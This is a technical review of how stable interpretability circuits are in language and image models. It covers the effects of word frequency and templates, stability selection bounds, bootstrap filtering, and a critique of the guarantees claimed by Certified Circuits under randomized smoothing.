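A negative result means little if the tests can't detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model has to either copy a token from the prompt or give an answer it memorized during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads impaired the copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling MLPs did the reverse, so the two rules depended on different components. In those six models, the circuits for the two rules had little in common, and the edges specific to one rule were of no use for the other.

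| Models and conditions | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, word frequency | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M, word frequency | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, word frequency | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B, word frequency | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B, word frequency | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Small transformers, two rules | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

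This is an easy case, because one rule relies on attention heads and the other on MLPs. A pretrained model might have two mechanisms that share most of their components, and those would be much harder to tell apart.

The tests can also miss small effects. An advantage on a circuit's own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the tests to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Bayat Makou and colleagues did find an own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. They argue that it comes from the way they corrupt the remaining edges, because it disappears when they set those edges to zero instead. But zeroing them also meant that, in the three largest models, the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, so there was almost no gain to compare between bands. When they replaced the remaining edges with their average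 activations, the own-band advantage in those three models was about 5 to 7 points, although it varied too much to be statistically significant. So a small amount of real specialization remains possible.

Another limit is that ACDC keeps or drops an edge for all token positions at once. If the model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words, these tests wouldn't detect the difference.

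The main result holds up in two further checks. The first used EAP-IG, which selected quite different edges from ACDC, but its circuits had no consistent advantage on their own band either. The second used subject–verb agreement with nouns of different frequencies. In that task, 94% to 99% of the benefit transferred, and only one of the five models had a statistically significant own-band advantage, of 1.9 points. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models they transferred worse than circuits for more common nouns. The one-sided transfer in the copying task therefore doesn't seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

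### How source-level evaluation hides the differences

Many circuit studies would have missed this because they use a more lenient test, called source-level evaluation. It keeps all the outgoing edges of every node that contributes at least one edge to the circuit, whereas an edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the method selected. In the example above, edges C and D leave the same head, so a source-level evaluation keeps both, whichever one ACDC selected. It therefore treats two different circuits as one and can't show that either edge alone would have been enough.

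Source-level evaluation also makes incomplete circuits look much better than they are. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions reach only about 12% accuracy alone, because strict agreement between searches leaves out edges that the task needs. Under source-level evaluation, the same edges reach about 97%. Across the five models, the difference ranged from 22 to 85 percentage points. A source-level score is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

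### When the sentences change

Differences in sentence structure have a much larger effect than differences in word frequency. Wu and colleagues used CEAP, their less noisy scoring method, to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from different templates for the same task. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

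Wu and colleagues describe one pair of prompts in detail. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with "senators", near the start. In "The teachers the parent", it has to agree with "parent", the last noun. The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they share about 160 edges. Wu and colleagues then tested each prompt with the other prompt's circuit. The scores are the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

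| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and … | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent … | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

On the "teachers" prompt, the model preferred the wrong verb form with the borrowed circuit. Wu and colleagues conclude that the patch pushed the model towards that form, and they warn that anyone who steers a model through a circuit can't predict the effect on unseen templates. The exchange clearly failed, but the patch may not have pushed the model the wrong way. Everything outside the circuit carries information from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which should by itself favour the wrong verb form. Wu and colleagues give no score for that prompt. If it is close to −0.224, the score with the borrowed circuit, then the circuit had little or no effect.

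The exchange worked fairly well in the other direction. This is also only one pair out of nearly half a million possible ones, so it proves that a circuit from one prompt can fail on another, but doesn't establish how often this happens.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, could make models use one circuit for all templates. One small coding model trained this way had 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. When it had to choose the right closing quotation mark, its circuits for different templates overlapped by 0.31, compared with 0.37 in an ordinary model with a similar test loss. On a second coding task, the overlap was 0.39 in both models. Overlap rose in models with even fewer nonzero weights, but so did the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. Sparse training therefore doesn't seem to merge the circuits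 for different templates.

### The same head with different inputs

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) offers more specific evidence of a real difference. Its method, ACC++, traces a circuit from a single prompt, without a corrupted version of it. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards. At each attention head, it removes incoming contributions, most important first, until the head no longer attends to the word in question. The removed contributions become the circuit's edges. Each edge represents a signal, which is what one component writes along one direction of the space that the head reads. Two circuits can therefore contain the same heads but differ in the signals that connect them.

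Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and both name orders, "Mary and John … John gave" and "John and Mary … John gave". In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that corresponded to the wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such clusters prompt families.

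Franco and colleagues then compared the signals that heads in GPT-2 small receive. One name mover, head 9 in layer 9, appears in the circuits for both name orders but receives very different signals in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is the second name. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the name mover picks out the name with that mark. When the recipient comes first, the mark would be on the wrong name, and the name mover relies on more general signals about repetition and parallel structure.

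A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. The descriptions still explain more than overlap does, because they give a possible reason why one method would work for one name order and not the other. A shared component also isn't proof of a shared mechanism. In a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues found that IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components but often different signals.

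These results don't contradict the frequency experiment, because changing the order of the names can change which strategy works, while swapping a common word for a rare one leaves the copying rule unchanged. But clusters alone don't prove that the mechanisms differ. A template could consistently bias the search towards one of two equivalent circuits, as word frequency did to a small extent. Ruling this out requires exchanging circuits between the clusters. Wu and colleagues report such an exchange in detail for only one pair of prompts, and Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco's team didn't test it.

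### Does a stable circuit generalize better?

If a model uses different mechanisms for different versions of a task, it may also do better on some versions than on others. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) looks for this connection by dividing a task into subtasks, scoring every edge on each subtask, and ranking the edges by score. The similarity of two subtasks is Spearman's rank correlation between their rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if the average correlation between subtasks is above ε for every division of the task that Sun considers. The method uses no cut-off, so small changes near the circuit's boundary can't distort the result.

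Sun tested Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on addition problems divided into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. With a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from problems with the longer number second, although the order does not change the sum. Accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders.

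Different circuits can also be appropriate. Sun tested Microsoft's phi-1.5 on logical expressions with and without parentheses. If the only operator is "not", parentheses never change the answer, yet phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits for the two forms, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. If an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "not (False and False)" is true, but "not False and False" is false. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits for these expressions, but its accuracy held up. So whether stability is desirable depends on whether the subtasks call for the same procedure.

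Differences in accuracy are a useful clue to separate mechanisms. In the frequency experiment, the four larger Pythia models solved at least 92.9% of the problems in every band, so their accuracy gave no reason to suspect any. But Sun's evidence is a correlation from a few models and tasks. The measure also gives each of Gemma-2-2B's 79,000 edges the same weight in the ranking, although most of them probably matter little for addition. Sun acknowledges that the measure can't tell two copies of the same procedure from two different procedures, but counts duplicates against a model anyway, arguing that a simpler model should generalize better.

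### Which tests can tell the two explanations apart?

Take the two name orders of IOI in GPT-2 small. A researcher who wants to know whether the model handles them differently could proceed as follows:

1. **Repeat the search several times for each name order.** If circuits for the same order differ as much as circuits for different orders, the name order explains none of the variation.
2. **Exchange the circuits.** Run each circuit on prompts with the other name order, keep only its own edges, and compare it with a circuit of similar size that comes from those prompts. If both circuits fail on the other order, they do different things. If only one fails, it may simply lack some edges that the other contains.
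3. **Return to the full model.** Corrupt the edges that appear for only one name order, hold possible backups at their clean values, and measure the damage on both kinds of prompts.

The exchange is the most useful single test, but it only shows what a circuit can do. Suppose the full model uses edge C for one name order and edge D for the other, although either edge would work for both. Both circuits would then pass the exchange, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model treats all the prompts alike. Similarly, Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish whether the model itself contains several independent routes.

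Corrupting edges in the full model can show whether it uses different parts for the two kinds of prompts. If corrupting C harms only the prompts with one name order and corrupting D harms only the others, it does. If each edge matters equally for both kinds, the choice between the circuits was arbitrary. The researcher must hold the backups fixed during this test. Otherwise D could compensate when C is corrupted, or the reverse, and both edges would look unimportant.

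## How can the stability of a single component be measured?

A mean Jaccard index doesn't show which components of a circuit to trust. Suppose two methods each return 20 edges per run. The first always returns the same 15 and takes the other five from a large pool, so two of its circuits have an index of about 0.6. The second picks all 20 at random from the same 27, so two of its circuits share 14.8 edges on average, and the index is again about 0.6. A researcher could rely on the 15 edges that the first method always returns, but each of the second method's 27 edges turns up in 74% of the runs, so none is more reliable than another.

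In real circuits, stability varies a lot from edge to edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on three datasets for each word-frequency band. They found that 57–82% of the edges common to all bands appeared in all three runs, while 87–93% of the edges specific to one band appeared in only one run.

The inclusion probability describes each component separately:

p(u) = P(the base algorithm keeps component u when it runs on D′)

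The base algorithm is an ordinary circuit discovery method, such as EAP-IG, and D′ is a randomly changed version of the concept dataset. There is usually no formula for p(u), so researchers estimate it by running the base algorithm many times and counting how often it keeps each component. An edge kept in 930 of 1,000 runs has an inclusion frequency of 0.93. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) varies the pruning settings instead of the examples, so the frequency measures sensitivity to the researcher's choices.

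Two independent runs share Σ p(u)² components on average, where p(u) is the probability that a run includes component u, so these probabilities largely determine how much circuits overlap. But different sets of probabilities can produce the same overlap, as with the two methods that have an index of 0.6.

### Three ways to vary the dataset

The value of p(u) depends on how D′ is sampled. The bootstrap samples with replacement, which simulates drawing a new dataset of the same size from the same source. A bootstrap sample from 100 prompts contains about 63 different ones.

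Subsampling draws a smaller number of examples without replacement, usually half of them. It imitates a researcher who collected less data.

Random deletion simulates losing a random part of the dataset. It drops each example independently with a fixed probability, so the number left varies between runs. Anani and colleagues use it because it lets them prove a result about datasets with a few examples inserted, deleted or replaced.

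The choice can change the result considerably. Take edges A and B again, the two candidates for the last place in a circuit. Suppose they average 1.00 and 0.90 over a dataset of 100 prompts, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Assuming normal distributions, A wins the place this often:

| How D′ is made | Different prompts per run | Runs in which A wins |
|---|---|---|
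| Bootstrap | about 63 | 76% |
| Subsample of 80 | 80 | 92% |
| Subsample of 50 | 50 | 76% |
| Deletion probability 0.6 | 40 on average | 72% |
| Deletion probability 0.95 | 5 on average | 56% |

An edge that looks stable with subsamples of 80 prompts appears only about half the time when deletion leaves just five. A study therefore has to report its subsampling scheme along with how often the edge appears.

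The bootstrap and half-size subsampling agree here because they give an average the same variance. The average of m examples drawn without replacement from n has variance σ²(1/m − 1/n), which for m = n/2 equals σ²/n, the variance under the bootstrap. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, also found that the two schemes give very similar estimates in practice. They point out that a frequency over half-size subsamples describes datasets of half the size, so it can understate how stable a component would be with all the data.

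*Selection of variables for multivariable models* (Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger case for subsampling. In its simulations of medical regression models, only subsampling estimated inclusion frequencies consistently, meaning the estimates approach the right value as the dataset grows. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison for circuits.

Random deletion can leave very little data. Anani and colleagues usually drop 60% of 50 images, so a run has 20 images on average. Their language experiments start with 100 prompts and use deletion probabilities of up to 0.99. At 0.99, a run has one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs have none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Frequencies computed from these runs mostly describe circuits from one or two prompts, and they also depend on what the software returns for an empty dataset.

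### Stability selection

The idea of counting selections comes from statistics. In *Stability Selection* (2008; journal version 2010), Meinshausen and Bühlmann sought a reliable way to pick the few relevant variables out of thousands. Their procedure runs a selection algorithm on about 100 random halves of the data and keeps every variable selected in at least a fraction τ of the runs, with τ usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

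One of their tests used the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so that the shuffled genes could be related to vitamin production only by chance. The Lasso, a standard regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, kept 14 shuffled genes when tuned in the usual way. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

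Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved a bound on the number of false selections:

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1) · N)

Here q is the average number of components that the algorithm keeps per run, and N is the number of candidates. For GPT-2 small, with N = 32,491 edges, q = 1,000 and τ = 0.9, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. If the algorithm does no worse than random guessing, it keeps any given false edge with a probability of at most 1,000/32,491, or 3.1%.
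2. Split the dataset into two halves with no examples in common. A false edge ends up in both circuits with a probability of at most 0.031², so on average at most 31 false edges do (q²/N).
3. An edge that passes the threshold is missing from at most 10% of the half-size runs. Even if no two of these misses fall in the same pair of halves, both halves keep the edge in at least 80% of the pairs (2τ − 1).
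4. Each false edge that passes thus accounts for at least 0.8 of the double selections in an average pair. There are at most 31 of these, so at most 31/0.8, or about 38, false edges can pass on average.

A limit of 38 expected false edges is useful only if many more edges than that pass. If 400 pass, at most about a tenth of them are false on average, but if only 50 pass, the limit allows about three quarters to be false. *Stability Selection* also shows that choosing q = √(0.8N) lowers the limit to one expected false edge, which for GPT-2 small means keeping no more than 161 edges per run.

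The bound grows with the square of q, so it is useless for large circuits. ResNet-101, an image network, has 3,840 channels at the points where Anani and colleagues look for circuits. If each run keeps 70% of them, the bound allows more than 2,300 false channels. The bound also fails with few candidates. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies stability selection to models of nucleotide sequences, notes that with about ten candidates the bound can exceed the number of candidates.

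Meinshausen and Bühlmann's second example is the closest precedent for circuits. It is a network of statistical dependencies between 160 genes, with 12,720 possible edges. They set the threshold so that the bound allowed 30 wrong edges. When they shuffled each gene's values separately, so that any edge would be wrong, the procedure returned very few edges or none.

### What is a false component?

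*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) stresses that the proof of the original bound depends on the false components being exchangeable. This means that the algorithm is equally likely to select any group of them as any other group of the same size. Circuits almost certainly violate this assumption. Edges that leave the same attention head carry the same activation, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and some edges have much noisier scores than others.

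Shah and Samworth removed it by redefining a false component as one that the algorithm keeps on a random half of the data no more often than chance, which is 3.1% of the time for GPT-2 small. They also draw the subsamples in pairs that share no examples. The limit is still 38 edges, but it now holds for any selection algorithm and any number of pairs, as long as the examples are drawn independently from one source. Under a mild extra assumption about the shape of a distribution, using 50 pairs lowers the limit to about 13.

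This definition suits circuits better than the original one. In regression, a false variable is one whose true coefficient is zero. Many edges in a language model have some tiny effect, and whether an edge is dispensable can depend on whether its backup still works, so there is no obvious list of false edges to count. But under the new definition, the base algorithm determines which edges count as false. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) takes the same approach and explicitly assumes that the selection probability reflects a variable's true relevance.

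The bound is also weak for borderline components. Suppose that, of the 1,000 edges in an average run, 300 have an inclusion probability of 0.5 or less. The general version of Shah and Samworth's theorem then allows up to 0.5/0.8 × 300, or about 188, such edges to pass the 0.9 threshold.

Redundancy can also make inclusion frequency misleading. Edges C and D carry the same information, and ACDC keeps one or the other. If each has an inclusion frequency of 50%, both look unreliable, although every circuit contains one of them. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* describes the same effect for correlated variables in regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often the algorithm selects at least one member of a group, which would give 100% for C and D. But the researcher must know which edges to group, and GPT-2 small has more than 500 million possible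 pairs of edges.

### Filtering edges by the sign of their scores

An inclusion frequency uses only the final decision to keep or drop a component. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, the competition entry by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, measures the stability of the scores instead. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges had both positive and negative EAP-IG scores for IOI, meaning that they helped the model on some samples and hindered it on others. The share was 6.5% for the language model Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

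The filter keeps an edge only if the interval μ ± 1.96 · s/√R from its R bootstrap runs lies entirely above a fixed threshold or, if μ is negative, entirely below a fixed threshold. Dividing by √R makes this interval too narrow. With R = 10, as in the competition, it is μ ± 0.62s. If the threshold is zero and the scores are normally distributed, an edge can pass even if 27% of the bootstrap datasets give it the opposite sign. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, that share could be 47%.

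Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with two other changes. One reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute score. The other replaces the greedy search with an integer linear program, which finds the set of edges with the highest total score that still forms a connected circuit. They tested the methods on six combinations of model and task, and the table shows their average validation results.

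| Selection method | Mean CPR (higher is better) | Mean CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.60 | 0.071 |
| Integer program | 2.60 | 0.072 |
| Greedy search with positive share | not tested | 0.069 |
| Greedy search with bootstrap filter | 2.76 | 0.147 |
| Integer program with bootstrap filter | 2.75 | 0.146 |
| Integer program with positive share | not tested | 0.068 |

The whole gain in CPR comes from the bootstrap filter, which raised CPR in all six cases, while the integer program made no difference on average. But the filter made CMD worse in four of the six cases and doubled its mean. The filtered circuits perform the task more strongly but behave less like the full model.

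For CPR, Nikankin and colleagues entered the integer program with the filter. On the public test data, this combination beat the greedy search in four of six cases, but the mean rose only from 2.54 to 2.56. For CMD, they left the filter out. This version also did better than the greedy search in four of six cases, but the mean got slightly worse, from 0.075 to 0.077.

More bootstrap runs didn't help either. Mean CPR was 2.77 with five runs, 2.76 with ten and 2.70 with fifteen. The experiments didn't test whether filtered circuits from different datasets are more alike than unfiltered ones, so they give no direct evidence that the filter makes circuits more stable.

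### How many runs are enough?

An edge's inclusion frequency is an estimate of its inclusion probability, and it becomes more precise with more runs. If the inclusion probability is 0.9, the frequency over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.03, so values between 0.84 and 0.96 are common. Each run either keeps the edge or drops it, so the number of inclusions follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson method uses this distribution to find a lower bound on the inclusion probability, which is the smallest value that gives at least an α chance of a count as high as the one observed or higher.

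Suppose a researcher wants to show, with a 0.1% risk of error (α = 0.001), that an edge's inclusion probability is above 0.9. If the true probability were exactly 0.9, the chance of 929 or more inclusions in 1,000 runs would be just under 0.1%, so 929 inclusions are enough for a single edge.

A required count of 929 is too low for testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small at once. If every edge had an inclusion probability of exactly 0.9, about 32 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00000003 per edge and raises the required count to 948. This keeps the chance of even one wrong decision below 0.1%. The correction is stricter than necessary, because most edges almost never enter the circuit and so would not pass by chance.

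With 100 runs, no edge can meet the corrected standard. Even if all 100 runs keep the edge, the lower bound is only 0.84, and raising it above 0.9 takes at least 165 unanimous runs. Anani and colleagues use 1,000 runs with the Bonferroni correction. They use a separate set of runs to guess whether each component belongs in the circuit, because testing a guess on the same runs used to make it would make the guess look too certain.

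The extra runs can take little computing time. For the image circuits, a component's score on one photograph doesn't depend on the other photographs, so Anani and colleagues compute all the scores once and reuse them. This reduced the time for 1,000 runs from 1,007 seconds to 2.4 seconds. The shortcut doesn't work for ACDC, where each decision depends on which edges the search has already removed.

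However, more runs can't make up for an unrepresentative dataset. Suppose the true means of A and B are 1.00 and 0.90, so that A wins in 76% of new datasets of 100 prompts. In one such dataset, A may lead by 0.24, and the bootstrap estimate of its inclusion probability is then 96%. In another, B may lead by 0.04, and the estimate for A drops to 39%. Differences of this size from the true lead are common. A thousand runs would measure either figure to within a few percentage points, but the binomial bound wouldn't show that both are far from 76%.

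## How does abstention work, and what does its guarantee promise?

When an edge turns up in 80% of the runs, an ordinary method must either keep it or drop it. Certified Circuits, the method of Anani and colleagues, can also abstain. It keeps the components that nearly every run keeps, drops those that nearly every run drops, and makes no decision on the rest. Abstaining allows a mathematical guarantee that the decisions it does make stay the same under a limited number of changes to the concept dataset. The guarantee holds in a weaker form than the paper states, and the largest numbers of changes that the paper reports it covers for language models are probably too high.

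### From votes to three possible decisions

Take the circuit for African crocodiles in ResNet-101. The concept dataset has 50 photographs, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Delete each photograph with probability p_del = 0.6, independently of the others. About 20 remain.
2. Run the base algorithm on the remaining photographs. It marks every channel as in or out, and each mark counts as one vote.
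3. Do this for a first batch of runs and note which mark each channel gets more often. This is the guess to test.
4. Do it 1,000 more times with fresh deletions and count the votes that agree with the guess.
5. Accept the guess if the count shows that its true probability is above the threshold τ = 0.95. Otherwise, abstain.

If p(u) is the inclusion probability of component u under these deletions, the rule is

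- **in** if p(u) > τ,
- **out** if 1 − p(u) > τ,
- **abstain** otherwise.

The threshold must be at least 0.5, since otherwise a component could qualify as both in and out.

With the Bonferroni correction, at least 982 of the 1,000 runs, or about 98%, must agree on whether to keep a channel, and at least 984 must agree on an edge of GPT-2 small. A channel that 960 runs keep gets no decision, nor does one that only 30 keep. If a channel's true inclusion probability is 0.97, it meets the definition of "in" but passes the test only about 1% of the time. At 0.98 it passes about 38% of the time, and at 0.99 almost always.

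The final circuit consists of the components marked "in". It excludes both those marked "out" and those on which the method abstains. At this deletion probability, edge A takes the last place in a circuit in 72% of the runs and edge B takes it in the other 28%. A top-K rule would include whichever edge scored higher in a given run, while Certified Circuits leaves out both.

### Randomized smoothing, SegCertify and RS-Del

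Anani and colleagues combined two earlier methods based on randomized smoothing, a technique developed to defend image classifiers against adversarial attacks. In these attacks, someone alters an image slightly to make the network misclassify it. The defender adds random noise to each of many copies of the image, classifies the copies and takes the most common class. If two images are almost identical, their noisy copies are hard to tell apart, so the share of copies in each class can't differ much between them. A class with a large majority for one image must also have a majority for every almost identical image.

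Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out in 2019 how near is near enough. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a class gets at least a share p of the copies, it remains the most common class for any change to the image of length up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, R is 0.41.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended this to segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. A street photograph of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels requires about two million decisions, and a guarantee for all of them fails if a single pixel is unstable. The paper's algorithm, SegCertify, therefore abstains on any pixel whose most common class isn't frequent enough to pass the threshold τ. These pixels tend to lie where two objects meet. In one test on street scenes, with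 τ = 0.75, SegCertify abstained on 7% of the pixels. Certified Circuits takes its threshold, its two batches of runs and its correction for multiple tests from SegCertify.

Gaussian noise makes no sense for a set of prompts or photographs, because the question is what happens when whole examples are added or removed. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) had solved a similar problem for malware detection. Their classifier reads a program file as a sequence of bytes, and an attacker may insert, delete or overwrite some of them. The edit distance between two files is the smallest number of such edits that turns one into the other. RS-Del deletes bytes at random and takes the most common classification of the shortened files. This also protects against insertions and overwriting, because two similar files often become identical once the deletions have removed the bytes that differ.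 With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the guarantee covered 137 edits for the median file in one dataset, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%.

Certified Circuits treats the concept dataset as a file and each example as a byte in it. It treats each component as a pixel, to be classified as "in" or "out" of the circuit.

### Why a few edits can't change the votes much

Suppose a researcher replaces one of the 50 crocodile photographs and runs the procedure on both versions of the dataset with the same random deletions, so the new photograph is deleted in exactly the same runs as the old one. In the 60% of runs where the photograph is deleted, the two subsamples are identical and the base algorithm returns the same circuit. Only the other 40% of runs can differ, so no channel's inclusion probability can change by more than 0.4.

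The same reasoning applies to an inserted or deleted photograph. After r edits, the two subsamples are identical whenever all the edited examples drop out, which has probability p_del^r. If p′(u) is the inclusion probability after the edits, then

|p′(u) − p(u)| ≤ 1 − p_del^r

A channel marked "in" starts with p(u) > τ, so after the edits

p′(u) > τ − 1 + p_del^r

The right-hand side is at least one half as long as p_del^r ≥ 1.5 − τ. Solving for r gives the certified radius, the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

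r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The argument for channels marked "out" is the same, with 1 − p(u) in place of p(u). Huang and colleagues prove the same bound less directly, by comparing the longest sequence that two files have in common.

With τ = 0.95, p_del^r has to be at least 0.55.

- For p_del = 0.6, one edit leaves 0.6 and two leave 0.36. The formula gives 1.17, so r = 1.
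- For p_del = 0.99, 59 edits leave 0.553 and 60 leave 0.547. The formula gives 59.48, so r = 59.

The radius depends only on the two settings the researcher chooses, so a circuit with a radius of 59 isn't necessarily more stable than one with a radius of 1. The votes determine which components get the guarantee. Raising the threshold does little to increase the radius. At p_del = 0.6, no threshold can give a radius of 2, because two edits leave fewer than half of the runs unaffected. To get a larger radius, the researcher has to delete more of the data in every run.

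The guarantee covers every possible edit within its radius, including the most damaging one. Someone could swap in a photograph of a bus, or search through thousands of crocodile photographs for the most disruptive one. Bootstrap resampling can't rule out damage from such edits, since it only shows what happens with typical samples. But a radius of 1 covers a change to only one of the 50 photographs, whereas a bootstrap sample of 50 leaves out about 18. The radius for image circuits is therefore far too small to cover the kind of resampling under which Méloux and colleagues saw language circuits change.

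### Does the decision itself stay the same?

Anani and colleagues state in their main theorem that a component marked "in" or "out" keeps that mark for every dataset within the radius, and they write in their summary for general readers that the circuit "will not change under a bounded number of dataset edits". The derivation above doesn't prove either claim, because it shows only that p′(u) stays above one half, and a component needs p′(u) above τ to remain "in". If p′(u) is between one half and τ, the method abstains and the component leaves the circuit.

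For example, suppose the base algorithm keeps a channel whenever at least one of six particular photographs survives the deletions. At p_del = 0.6, the channel's inclusion probability is 1 − 0.6⁶ = 0.953, just above the threshold, so the channel is in the circuit. If the researcher removes one of the six photographs, the probability falls to 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922, and the method abstains. This single edit is within the radius of 1, yet it changes the circuit. Adding the photograph back would return the channel to the circuit, so an edit can also bring in a channel that was absent.

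With an inclusion probability of 0.953, this channel would almost never get the 982 votes that the test requires. But one photograph can still change the result when the inclusion probability is higher. If the channel depended on eight photographs instead of six, it would pass the test about 67% of the time, and removing one photograph would lower that to about 3%.

At this deletion probability, no component's decision is safe from every possible edit, even when the vote is unanimous. Suppose every run keeps a channel, and the researcher then adds a photograph on which a rival channel has such an extreme score that it takes the first channel's place whenever the photograph is present. The photograph survives in 40% of the runs, so the first channel's inclusion probability falls from 1 to 0.6.

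The proof in the paper's appendix has the same gap. Anani and colleagues first define a majority label for each component, which is "in" or "out", whichever is more probable, with no option to abstain. They correctly show that this label stays the same within the radius, but then conclude that the thresholded decision does too, which doesn't follow.

What the proof does establish is still useful:

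- If a component is in the certified circuit, it has an inclusion probability above one half for every dataset within the radius. A researcher who edits the dataset and keeps everything that most runs keep should find it again, provided that there are enough runs to recognize a narrow majority.
- A component can't switch from "in" to "out" or back. At τ = 0.95, such a switch takes a change of more than 0.9 in the inclusion probability. With p_del = 0.6, even four edits can change it by at most 0.87, so this part of the guarantee reaches further than the stated radius of 1.

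A guarantee for the decision itself would need a much smaller radius. For a component that every possible run keeps, the inclusion probability after r edits is at least p_del^r, and this has to stay above τ. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.99, that allows five edits instead of 59, and fewer for components on which runs don't all agree.

### Where the overstatement comes from

The claim that the thresholded output stays the same within the radius goes back to SegCertify. Fischer and colleagues' proof relies on the theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which is about the most common class. Suppose a pixel's class depends on which side of a straight boundary the image lies, and the correct class gets 96% of the noisy copies. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.95, the radius is 0.41. Yet moving the image by only 0.05 towards the boundary lowers the share to 94%, which is below τ, so SegCertify abstains. Two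 earlier papers with Anani as lead author, *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), repeat the claim.

Huang and colleagues avoid this mistake because their theorem is about the most common verdict, which always exists. RS-Del abstains only when there are too few samples to identify that verdict confidently, so abstention isn't one of the outputs the theorem covers.

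For pixels, the difference may be fairly harmless. An attacker can't turn "pedestrian" into "road" within the radius, and a car that gets no answer for a few pixels can slow down. In a circuit, abstaining on a component has the same effect as labelling it "out", because the component is missing either way. A researcher who wants to know whether a small change to the data would change the explanation therefore needs the stronger statement, which the proof doesn't supply.

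In the March 2026 preprint, Anani and colleagues state the theorem for datasets *fewer than* r edits away. For the image circuits, where r = 1, this would cover no edits. The wording looks like a slip, since their proof covers up to r edits and their introduction describes the radius that way.

The theorem also applies to exact inclusion probabilities, but the method only estimates them. Components close to the 98% mark can pass in one set of runs and fail in the next, so the computed circuit can change even if the dataset doesn't. Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 40 times on the same photographs for 100 ImageNet classes. The mean Jaccard index between two repetitions was 0.973, and no pair fell below 0.95 even in the ten least stable classes. Random deletion therefore adds little noise with 1,000 runs.

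### Large radii and empty runs

For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59 on concept datasets of 100 prompts. They tried nine combinations of threshold and deletion probability and, for each task and type of test prompt, picked the one that produced the most accurate circuit. The table shows the chosen settings. IOI-Hard is a version of IOI with longer prompts, and "altered" test prompts contain distracting text that the concept dataset lacks.

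| Task and test prompts | τ | p_del | Radius | Mean prompts per run | Runs with no prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9 | 5 | 0.6% |
| IOI, altered | 0.85 | 0.95 | 8 | 5 | 0.6% |
| IOI-Hard, both | 0.85 | 0.99 | 42 | 1 | 37% |
| Greater-Than, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.99 | 50 | 1 | 37% |
| Greater-Than, altered | 0.95 | 0.99 | 59 | 1 | 37% |

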